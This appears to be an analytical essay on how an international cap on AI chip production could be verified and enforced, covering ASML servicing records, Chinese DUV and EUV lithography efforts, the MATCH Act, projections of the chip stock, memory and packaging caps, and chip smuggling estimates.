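Washington has considered giving up this source of information in China. Fortune (2024) reported in April 2024 that the Biden administration was pressing the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold to Chinese customers before Dutch export controls took effect. The Senate version of the MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would end servicing of immersion machines in China.

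A servicing ban would probably reduce Chinese chip output, since machines without spare parts and expert repairs eventually break down, though nobody outside the industry knows how quickly. Fouquet reportedly argued in *Silicon Valley & The World*, a conversation hosted by the news outlet Semafor, that another party would service the machines if ASML stopped, and that servicing them lets ASML keep some control. @lithos_graphein argues similarly, but in stronger terms, that a ban would leave Chinese toolmakers free to take the machines apart and give them the operating data ASML uses to improve its designs.

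ASML and the essay's author both have reasons to oppose a ban, since ASML earns money from servicing and the author has spent a career in the industry. But they are right that a ban would leave governments with less information. It would slow production, but governments would no longer know how much there was. ASML's record of machines in China would stop being updated the day the ban took effect. After a year, nobody outside China could be sure which machines still ran, which had moved and which had been used as spare parts for the others.

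Continuing to service the machines in exchange for reports would make more sense for an agreement. ASML could refuse parts and repairs for any machine that was not at its declared location. If a country expelled ASML's engineers, its rivals would learn within days that something had changed, even if they couldn't tell what.

ASML's customers expect it to protect their secrets, and a fab might refuse to admit service engineers who reported to a foreign government. A more fundamental difficulty is that service visits take place inside the fab with the owner's permission, which makes them a form of on-site inspection. A production limit that relies on service records therefore can't be checked entirely from outside, although chipmakers have a strong commercial reason to keep allowing the visits because they need the repairs.

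### What a rival government could see

Few of these records are open to a government that has no special relationship with ASML or the Netherlands:

| Record | What it shows | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's financial reports | Yearly sales of EUV and DUV machines, revenue from service and upgrades | Anyone |
| Customs statistics | Exports and imports of chipmaking equipment by country | Anyone, in broad categories |
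| Export licenses | Approved buyers and destinations | The exporting government and the company |
| Zeiss's delivery records | How many sets of optics ASML received | Zeiss and ASML |
| Installation and service records | Location, condition, upgrades and retirement of each machine | ASML and, for its own machines, the chipmaker |

A rival could check roughly how many EUV machines ASML sells each year, but it would have to take on trust where they are, how fast they run and how many have been retired. It might learn more through spies, though it could hardly publish what they found. American officials faced this problem when they accused ASML and then refused to show their evidence.

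Verification would be harder for China than for the United States. If ASML is right that China has none of its EUV machines, the United States needs only to confirm that there are none, and a single photograph could disprove it. China would have to verify more than 300 machines in countries that are mostly friendly to the United States. It could learn from public sales figures how fast the fleet was growing, but not whether a particular fab had received extra machines or a software upgrade. China would have good reason to reject a tool cap if a Dutch company that has to obey American export rules held the only records.

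An agreement could give both sides the same register of serial numbers, along with declarations from ASML, Zeiss and each chipmaker for auditors to compare. Auditors would need to see every machine, including the decommissioned ones. If one of the 340 machines were missing, a random check of 34 would have only a 10 percent chance of revealing it. Checking them all is feasible because the machines are large, rarely move and stand together in a limited number of fabs, but every country with an EUV machine would have to let the auditors in.

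## Whether advanced chips can be made outside an EUV limit

A complete register of ASML's EUV machines would still not cover chips made without them. China already makes AI chips on older immersion DUV machines, has begun to build such machines itself, and is developing its own EUV machines. Its output is small so far, and a cap based on ASML's EUV deliveries would be worth having only while that output stays small.

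### How multi-patterning works

The thinnest line that immersion DUV can print in one exposure is about 36 nanometers wide. With gaps of the same width, the lines repeat every 72 nanometers. A 7-nanometer process needs some wires that repeat about every 40 nanometers, so the fab prints them in two rounds:

1. Engineers split the layer's pattern between two masks, each with every other line.
2. The machine exposes the first mask, and etching cuts those lines into a hard film on the wafer.
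3. The fab coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and exposes the second mask, shifted so that its lines fall in the gaps.
4. Another etch adds these lines to the film, and a final one transfers the whole pattern to the layer below.

The combined lines can repeat every 36 nanometers. Some features are even closer together, such as the fins, thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. To make these, the fab prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film and removes the line. This leaves two sidewalls in place of each line, which doubles the number of lines, and repeating the procedure doubles it again. This method takes fewer precise exposures but more deposition and etching, plus extra exposures to cut the lines to length.

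A modern 7-nanometer chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). About a dozen critical layers need two to four DUV exposures where EUV needs one, which adds 12 to 36 exposures. AEI estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

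Each extra round of exposure and etching is another chance to ruin a chip. If the second exposure lands a few nanometers off, some gaps become too narrow and neighboring wires touch. Suppose each round on a critical layer leaves 98 percent of the chips unharmed. Then 78 percent still work after 12 rounds, 62 percent after 24, and 38 percent after 48.

Costs rise with the number of steps and the number of failures. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80 percent, a working chip costs SMIC nearly six times as much. A company with foreign competitors could not survive at that cost, but SMIC can because Huawei has few other suppliers and the Chinese state wants the chips.

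### What SMIC and Huawei make with it

SMIC has sold 7-nanometer chips since 2022. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from AI Futures Project and The Substrate, reports that TSMC reached that generation in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometer chips. SMIC has also been trying to make 5-nanometer chips, but apparently hasn't reached a viable yield. Progress within a generation is harder to judge from outside. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that SMIC has used multi-patterning to place transistor gates closer together than Intel does in its recent 18A process, though at far higher cost. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its Beijing plants for 7- and 14-nanometer chips.

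Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 of its Ascend AI accelerators in 2025, but most of them used chips that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. That stockpile is running out. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies (a die is a single chip cut from the wafer). Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the target would be enough for about 800,000 910Cs, no more than the number of accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025. Chinese fabs would now have to make the dies, and AEI thinks they almost certainly can. Elsewhere in the same paper, AEI writes of "millions" of dies, but it puts China's present capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led chip industry's.

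Neither company publishes how many wafers it starts for AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate this from the number of dies. The table assumes 60 dies per wafer, 60 immersion exposures per wafer, and 1.2 million exposures per machine per year, half the theoretical maximum given by AEI.

| Yield | Wafer starts per month for 1.6 million dies a year | Immersion machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11,100 | 7 |
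| 50% | 4,400 | 3 |
| 80% | 2,800 | 2 |

Even at the lowest yield, seven machines would be enough, and China has 300 to 350 by outside estimates. Many of those are used for memory and ordinary chips, and some may not align accurately enough for 7-nanometer work. Still, low yields or the supply of high-bandwidth memory, packaging or other chipmaking equipment probably limit Huawei today, rather than a shortage of immersion machines. If so, a cap on new immersion machines would take years to affect China's AI chip output, because the existing machines have so much spare capacity.

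### Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion machines. The headline overstates the scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, compared with 130 a year at ASML. If Chinese fabs received about 50 of ASML's immersion machines in 2025, and the Chinese machines worked as well, five would replace a tenth of a year's imports and 20 would replace two-fifths.

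Chinese fabs probably don't yet make advanced chips with domestic lithography machines. They have avoided these machines whenever they could get ASML's, and a supply chain executive told Nikkei that local lithography was "still a blank spot". *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that Huawei is trying to change this by funding the toolmakers and pushing their machines into fabs. SMIC and Huawei are both testing an advanced immersion machine that the Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng helped develop.

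The report also claims that the machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both claims are true, the lenses reached Yuliangsheng indirectly, perhaps from dismantled ASML machines. Relying on such a supply would limit how many machines Yuliangsheng could build. It would also be a reason to track optics as well as finished machines, since an auditor who knew the serial number of every Zeiss lens might trace where these came from.

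AI Futures Project and The Substrate expect China to need until the mid-2030s to make 7-nanometer chips on its own immersion machines at commercial scale, and until the late 2030s for EUV. They take the time that ASML and its customers needed and add it to the date when China reached a comparable stage. For example, they match Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML had a machine suitable for 7-nanometer chips eight years later, and TSMC began producing such chips three years after that, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China. Their other calculations widen the ranges to 2032–2038 for immersion DUV and 2037–2044 for EUV.

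ASML's history is a sensible starting point for the forecast, but it is the history of only one company. China can hire ASML's former engineers, steal its secrets, and copy a design that ASML had to discover. AI may also help China a great deal with simulation and software, which the forecast treats as a large uncertainty. But China's suppliers of optics and chemicals are much weaker than ASML's were.

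A more serious limitation for an arms control agreement is that the forecast is about commercial-scale production. ASML's customers would not use EUV in production until it was reliable and cheap enough to make a profit. A government building a secret stock of chips might accept a machine that often broke down and wasted most of its wafers, so it could make useful chips in violation of the agreement years before the machine was commercially viable.

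### China's EUV program

Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Shenzhen prototype had been generating EUV light since early that year but had not made a working chip. It is much larger than ASML's machines and fills almost a whole factory floor, because its builders enlarged it to increase its power. Its main weakness is the optics. The team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss, and the optical system, supplied by a Chinese institute, still needs much improvement.

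The builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the final buyer. They also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while cameras film their desks. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

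Reported progress since then has been modest. In October 2026, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine. ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that the Langdao Silex source was three to five years from mass production.

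Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that Chinese announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Ahn recalls China claiming to have a DUV machine some years ago but has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Startups seeking money also have reason to exaggerate. The Shenzhen project is different because its managers tried hard to keep it secret, even giving recruits false names.

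A rough calculation shows that an EUV machine too slow to be commercially viable could still make enough AI chips to matter. ASML's 250-watt machines exposed about 125 wafers an hour. If half the time per wafer was exposure and half was handling, the same machine with a 15-watt source would expose about 14 an hour. Running three-quarters of the time, with 18 EUV exposures per wafer and 60 processors per wafer, of which 20 percent work, it would make about 60,000 working processors a year. No company would buy such a machine, but its yearly output would fill six data centers of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. China would first need good enough mirrors, and nothing made public suggests that it has them.

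### Other ways to print a chip

Several groups are working on light sources that don't use tin droplets. The American company xLight wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and pipe it into ASML's machines, so a count of those machines would still cover its customers. Another American company, Substrate, is working on X-ray lithography. In China, a group associated with Tsinghua University has reportedly received funding for a site to test an accelerator-based source. AI Futures Project and The Substrate describe all these efforts as early-stage. No one appears to mass-produce advanced logic chips by nanoimprint, which presses the pattern into the resist with a mold.

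Liu describes how Chinese companies are also trying to get more from chips they can already make, by packaging several together or improving the whole system. *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (Kuo, 2026) reports Zeiss's view that packaging improves performance but cannot fully replace EUV. Zeiss profits from EUV, but its claim is reasonable, since older chips use more electricity for the same work even when packaged together. A country with plenty of electricity can still use them but will spend more on power.

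### What outsiders would still see

| Route around an EUV cap | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a count of ASML's EUV deliveries | What satellites would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-patterning on imported machines | In production at 7 nanometers | None of the output is covered, though ASML's DUV records cover the machines | The fab, which looks like one for older chips |
| Multi-patterning on Chinese machines | Small numbers, in testing | No ASML record covers the machines or the output | The same fab |
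| Chinese EUV | Prototype without working chips | The count stays at zero for China | A production fab, but probably not a prototype |
| New light sources | Research | Not covered, unless they feed ASML's machines | The fab, and perhaps an accelerator beside it |

All these routes still need a large fab. Multi-patterning may make the fab easier to see, because it takes more machines and floor space to produce the same number of wafers. A cap on fabs would therefore be harder to evade than a cap on EUV machines, as long as it did not restrict only fabs that use EUV. That definition would exempt every plant that makes Huawei's AI chips today.

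Satellites would not reveal that a state had put better machines and new recipes into an existing fab that had made car chips for years. AEI reports that SMIC has been testing an immersion machine designed for 28-nanometer chips in its 7-nanometer process. An agreement would have to cover every fab with immersion machines, including much of the ordinary chip industry, or provide for inspectors to find out which fabs make AI chips.

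Trade records could give some warning of Chinese EUV even if ASML's count stayed at zero. AI Futures Project and The Substrate note that Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV photoresist and hold less than 1 percent of the market even for two of the main DUV types. Japan would therefore be the likely supplier. A country with no declared EUV machines has little use for EUV photoresist, so regular purchases would be suspicious. A laboratory could still get small amounts undetected through intermediaries, as happened with the machine parts.

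### The MATCH Act

The main American attempt to close the immersion DUV route is the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act). Members of both parties introduced it in both houses of Congress on April 2, 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) and Tom's Hardware describe its main terms:

- No one could export immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China.
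- The law itself would name five Chinese chip firms as restricted, so officials could not quietly exempt them.
- Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology.
- ASML could no longer maintain, update or supply parts for the immersion machines already in China.

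An amendment to the text dropped a ban on a type of etching machine that works at very low temperatures. A version submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June added that agencies should consult allies when they draw up their yearly list of critical equipment and fabs.

The MATCH Act is not yet law. 葉 (2026) reported on December 5, in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, that lawmakers were trying to include it in the 2027 defense bill, with a final vote expected before the holiday recess. JPMorgan estimated that the controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to the same article.

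The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" before a summit on December 2, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Jetten will appeal to Congress directly. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and requires licenses for advanced immersion machines, but it objects to Washington making these decisions. Quell reports that the cabinet is also preparing for the bill to pass.

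### Do restrictions create rival suppliers?

Supporters of the bill think China will build its own lithography industry whatever the West does, so the West should at least stop helping. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually pushed ASML out of the market. AEI calls immersion DUV a loophole that could undermine the whole system of chip controls. It recommends judging machines by their technical capabilities rather than by what buyers say they will make, refusing exports to China by default, and ending service for the more capable machines. Ending service would matter most in the short run. AEI says the machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and that without a service ban China could keep its fleet running indefinitely.

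ASML argues that tighter controls would produce the competitor that US officials fear. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML's chief executive has defended continued servicing on similar grounds. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry group, expects domestic lithography to gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Like ASML, Chinese commentators are not neutral, since they want the controls lifted.

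The mechanism they describe is real, though. A new toolmaker needs fabs that will run its unreliable machines on real wafers and report what goes wrong. No fab does this willingly when it can buy from ASML, but export controls remove that choice. Sales by Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines have risen sharply as controls pushed fabs toward them. @lithos_graphein adds that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's but Nikon still cannot get them into advanced fabs, and argues that continued sales of some ASML machines would keep Chinese rivals out in the same way.

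But China wanted its own lithography machines long before the controls. The state-backed toolmaker SMEE was founded in 2002, and a 2015 industrial plan made EUV a goal. Reuters describes the current effort as a six-year initiative, which puts its start around 2019, the year the Netherlands blocked China's first EUV purchase. The controls seem to have added urgency, money and willing customers to an existing ambition. They also worked, since China has no ASML EUV machines and its AI chip output remains small. The Dutch and American governments limited China's chip output now and accepted that its own development would be faster later. That exchange looks worse for immersion DUV, because China already has the machines, and a service ban would give its engineers a reason to take them apart and the freedom to do it.

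### Whether a shared limit would have the same effect

The argument about rival suppliers is about controls that one group of countries imposes on another. Under those controls, China breaks no promise by building its own machines, and it gains from each one because its competitors keep expanding. If an agreement capped machines from every maker, a Chinese machine above the cap would be a violation, and American, Taiwanese and Korean fabs would have to stop growing too. A new toolmaker would also lose its guaranteed customers, because a fab at its limit could not add a machine from anyone.

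The security motive would remain, because a government that expects an agreement to collapse will want its own toolmakers ready. A freeze at present numbers would strengthen that motive for China, since it would leave more than 300 EUV machines outside the country and none inside. China would be unlikely to sign without something in return, and if it did sign under pressure, it would have strong reason to continue its research in secret. Countries outside the agreement might also start making chips, because scarcity would raise prices.

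One option is to let China buy and service a fixed number of ASML machines in exchange for ending its own production. Every machine would then have a maker that kept records, and Chinese fabs would have little use for inferior machines. But China would get more capacity at once and could then leave the agreement, as Scher and colleagues fear. A more cautious version would continue service for the immersion machines already in China but allow no new ones.

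Negotiators would also have to decide whether the limit covered research. A ban on developing lithography machines would be almost impossible to check from outside. The Shenzhen prototype ran for most of a year before the public learned of it, and it came out only because people who knew about the project talked. A ban on using new machines in production would be easier to enforce, because the machines would have to go into large fabs and process many thousands of wafers. But it would let every party develop its machines to the point where production could begin, which would shorten the years of warning that a production limit is supposed to provide.

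## How much a production cap would slow AI, and how soon

If every fab stopped making AI chips tomorrow, the leading AI companies would run short of computing power within about a year. A ban on new fabs is the limit that satellites can check best, but it would also be the slowest to work. It would take at least three years to have any effect, and possibly much longer, because AI uses only a small share of the wafers that existing leading-edge fabs process.

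### A model of the chip stock

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but the figure almost certainly measures computing power rather than the number of chips. It matches the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The difference matters because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 processors as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

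The stock tripled in 2025, so manufacturers added about 13.5 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, manufacturers would add about 34 million in 2026, and the stock would reach about 54 million by the end of the year. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists shipments by five vendors that total 4.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, and the same growth rate from there gives a similar 33 million for 2026.

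The model below compares four paths from January 1, 2027. It makes these assumptions:

- **Starting stock:** 54 million H100-equivalents, of which 34 million date from 2026, 13.5 million from 2025, 5 million from 2024 and the rest from 2023.
- **Lifetime:** every chip works for six years. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, and owners would probably keep chips longer if they couldn't replace them.
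- **Fast growth:** yearly output keeps growing 2.5-fold.
- **Slow growth:** spending on chips stays level, and output grows 30 percent a year because chips become that much more cost-effective, as they have in the past.
- **Flat output:** fabs make 34 million H100-equivalents every year.
- **Halt:** manufacturers ship no new AI chips.

| End of year | Fast growth | Slow growth | Flat output | Halt |
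|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 2027 | 138 | 98 | 88 | 54 |
| 2028 | 350 | 155 | 121 | 54 |
| 2029 | 870 | 227 | 153 | 52 |
| 2030 | 2,200 | 318 | 182 | 47 |
| 2031 | 5,500 | 430 | 202 | 34 |

All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents. Fast growth can't last five years without an economic transformation. Companies' yearly spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of world output. Even if chips became 30 percent more cost-effective each year, spending would have to almost double annually, reaching about $26 trillion in 2031. Without a cap, the actual figures would probably fall between the first two columns. Epoch AI already sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

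If output stayed flat at the 2026 level, the stock would still nearly quadruple in five years, to 202 million at the end of 2031. It would reach that level in the middle of 2028 with fast growth in output, or in the second half of 2029 with slow growth. A cap at the 2026 level would put AI developers two to three and a half years behind in hardware by the end of 2031, but they would hardly notice it in the first year if growth was slowing anyway.

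The effect of a halt depends heavily on how long chips last. The stock would fall to zero by the end of 2031 if they all lasted five years, or by the end of 2029 if they all lasted three. Real chips fail gradually, and owners often retire working chips because newer ones cost less to run. A halt would remove that reason, so even six years may underestimate how long chips would last.

If fabs stopped making logic dies, the computing power in operation would keep growing for seven to ten months. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. A data center then needs another three to six months to bring the chip into use. At the current pace, dies already in production would add about 14 million H100-equivalents to the last column.

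The leading AI companies could keep growing for a while by taking computing power from others. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading developers had 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. That was less than two-fifths of the roughly 16 million in operation. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as selecting social media posts. The leaders' share has probably risen since, because OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total grew. If the five now use half, one more doubling would exhaust the supply, and at OpenAI's pace a doubling takes six months. Chips still on their way to data centers would extend this to about a year.

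The starting figures are also uncertain, because Epoch AI infers most sales from company revenue and estimated prices. Its figures for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which would change the starting stock but not the order of the four paths.

### Why a ban on new fabs acts late

A fab begun the day before a ban would start adding to the world's usable computing power about four years later, after the fab is built, the first wafers spend months in production, and the finished chips are installed. A ban that exempted fabs already under construction would leave chip output on its previous path until about 2030.

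If a ban on new fabs kept output level after the end of 2029, the stock on the slow-growth path would be about 360 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2031 instead of 430 million, a reduction of 17 percent after five years. On the fast-growth path, the same ban would cut the stock by about 65 percent, but the stock would still reach 1.9 billion, or 35 times the present level.

Governments could act sooner by stopping work on half-built fabs. But owners would already have spent billions of dollars on each, and the countries with the most construction under way would lose the most. Those countries would have good reason to delay signing until their fabs were complete.

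A tool cap would work faster than a fab ban if it covered upgrades and machines already on order. The machines ordered from ASML for 2027 would enlarge the world's EUV fleet by almost a quarter. Canceling those orders would reduce chip output from about 2028, because a new machine takes more than a year to start producing chips for sale.

### Room to grow inside existing fabs

Even if no fab or machine were ever added, AI chip output could keep rising for years. Four factors determine it:

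AI computing power made per year = leading-edge wafers × share used for AI × working chips per wafer × computing power per chip

A fab cap limits the number of wafers but not the share used for AI, which has the most room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometer wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. The total was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so AI took about 400,000. If one EUV machine can handle 1,900 to 4,500 wafers a month, 7 to 18 of the more than 300 machines in use could have done all the EUV work on those AI processors. Their memory chips would have needed additional machines.

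With 2025 designs and yields, every 1 percent of leading-edge wafers moved from phones to AI would add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year, more than Huawei's whole production. AI's share of these wafers has probably grown to about a fifth in 2026, assuming each wafer now carries 30 percent more computing power and total wafer supply grew modestly. The share should rise further because Rubin chips will use the 3-nanometer process, which has many other customers.

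Chipmakers can switch a fab to a different chip within months. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nvidia made about 250,000 H200 processors for Chinese customers early in 2026 and reportedly stopped in March while it waited for Beijing to allow the imports. It shifted the capacity to Rubin chips for American buyers, then announced later that month that it would start making H200s again. Both products were AI chips, but TSMC could move wafers from phone chips to AI chips in the same way.

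Better yields also add chips without adding wafers. If a fab raised the yield of a large AI processor from 65 to 80 percent, it would get 23 percent more working chips from the same wafers.

New designs then increase the computing power of each chip, though raw comparisons can exaggerate the gain. By Epoch AI's conversion, a B200 equals 2.5 H100s, but it contains two large dies where the H100 has one, so the gain per die is only about 26 percent. Google's chips are improving quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of these chips rose 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip became about a fifth more powerful in three months because Google was moving to a newer model.

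Together these changes could be large:

| Change, with the number of wafers fixed | Effect on AI output |
|---|---|
| AI's share of wafers rises from 20 to 50 percent | × 2.5 |
| Yield rises from 65 to 80 percent | × 1.23 |
| New designs do 26 percent more per die | × 1.26 |
| **All three** | **× 3.9** |

A 3.9-fold increase would satisfy demand for about a year and a half on the fast-growth path and for five years on the slow one. A freeze on leading-edge wafers would therefore have no effect on AI before 2028, and might have none before 2032.

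The H100-equivalent measures arithmetic but not memory or the connections between chips, so it misses some progress. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. If an agreement capped output in H100-equivalents, designers could focus on memory and connections, which would still let AI companies serve many more users each year.

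### Capping memory or packaging instead

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and a cap on either would start to limit AI chip production much sooner than a cap on fabs. In 2025 the same four designers bought more than 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and used more than 90 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. If production of either component stopped growing, AI companies could get at most about a tenth more of it by outbidding the remaining customers.

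The tighter limit has shifted from packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and the four designers' share of packaging fell to 80 to 85 percent. HBM became the bottleneck in 2025, as designers put more memory into each chip, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. All three HBM manufacturers are effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

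Packaging capacity can grow fast. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, almost five times as many. No company could have built leading-edge fabs at that speed. A packaging cap would start to work immediately, but a government that wanted to break it could build a new packaging plant faster than a new fab, so rivals would get less warning.

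HBM is the better candidate for a cap because it is made in memory fabs, which are as large and slow to build as logic fabs. But the three companies that make HBM also make ordinary memory, and could shift wafers from one to the other. Inspectors would have to check what each memory fab made, or governments would have to rely on the sales records of companies in South Korea and the United States. The cap would also have to count gigabytes, since Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the H200. Even then, designers could build chips that need less memory for the same work.

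Announcing any cap in advance would encourage buyers to stockpile. In December 2024, as the United States prepared to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers. That would be enough for almost 900,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each.

### Costs for other chip users

A cap on leading-edge fabs would hurt phone and computer buyers before it hurt AI companies, because AI companies can pay much more for a wafer. Nvidia has earned about $25,000 for each H100-class processor, so a wafer with 39 working processors brings in almost $1 million. If 600 phone processors fit on a wafer and sold for $100 each, they would bring in $60,000. If AI's share of a fixed supply rose from 20 to 50 percent, other buyers would lose more than a third of their leading-edge wafers.

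Phone makers could fall back on older processes, but buyers would pay more or wait longer for improvements in speed and battery life. Companies that sell ordinary servers and networking equipment would face the same choice. No one seems to have published an estimate of what this would cost, which is a serious gap in the case for a fab cap.

The costs would also differ between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a study that traced chips through Chinese and American industries and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The study considered a crisis over Taiwan and a trade split, not an agreed cap, but a cap would raise prices through the same industries. A halt to AI chip production would also preserve a sevenfold American lead in computing power, since about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in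 the United States and 10 percent in China.

A cap on HBM would spare most other users, since almost all HBM goes into AI chips. It would probably help people who buy ordinary memory, because memory makers would have less reason to switch their fabs to HBM.

### Smuggled chips and borrowed dies

A production cap limits how many chips the world makes, but not who gets them. Chips can be smuggled in large numbers even when sellers and governments try to prevent it, as has happened under American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

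Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first added up the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers reduced this total for allegations that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived, then scaled it up to 530,000, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one handled, which gave 700,000. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on a few journalists' findings and some cases appear in both.

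The CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 is in line with this. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. The smuggled computing power grew faster, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers had moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Two alleged schemes account for almost 90 percent of the known cases. In the larger one, Fortune (2026) reports, federal prosecutors accuse a cofounder of the American company Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The cofounder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's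 sites, and nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went.

Trade records can reveal large flows even when they miss individual deals. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, whereas Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Searches for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap.

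Huawei got around the controls at an earlier stage. Front companies ordered dies from TSMC, which did not know that Huawei was the real customer, and Huawei built them into its own accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, with two dies each, and 200,000 single-die 910Bs in 2025. These contained 1.4 million dies and provided about 530,000 H100-equivalents, a little more than smugglers brought into China that year. If TSMC made most of the dies, as AEI's account suggests, front companies had obtained roughly a million.

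A register that began with finished Nvidia chips would have missed these dies. Inspectors would have to start at the fab and identify the real customer. Under a worldwide production cap, the dies would at least have counted toward TSMC's total, wherever they went afterward.

### How much a hidden program could hold

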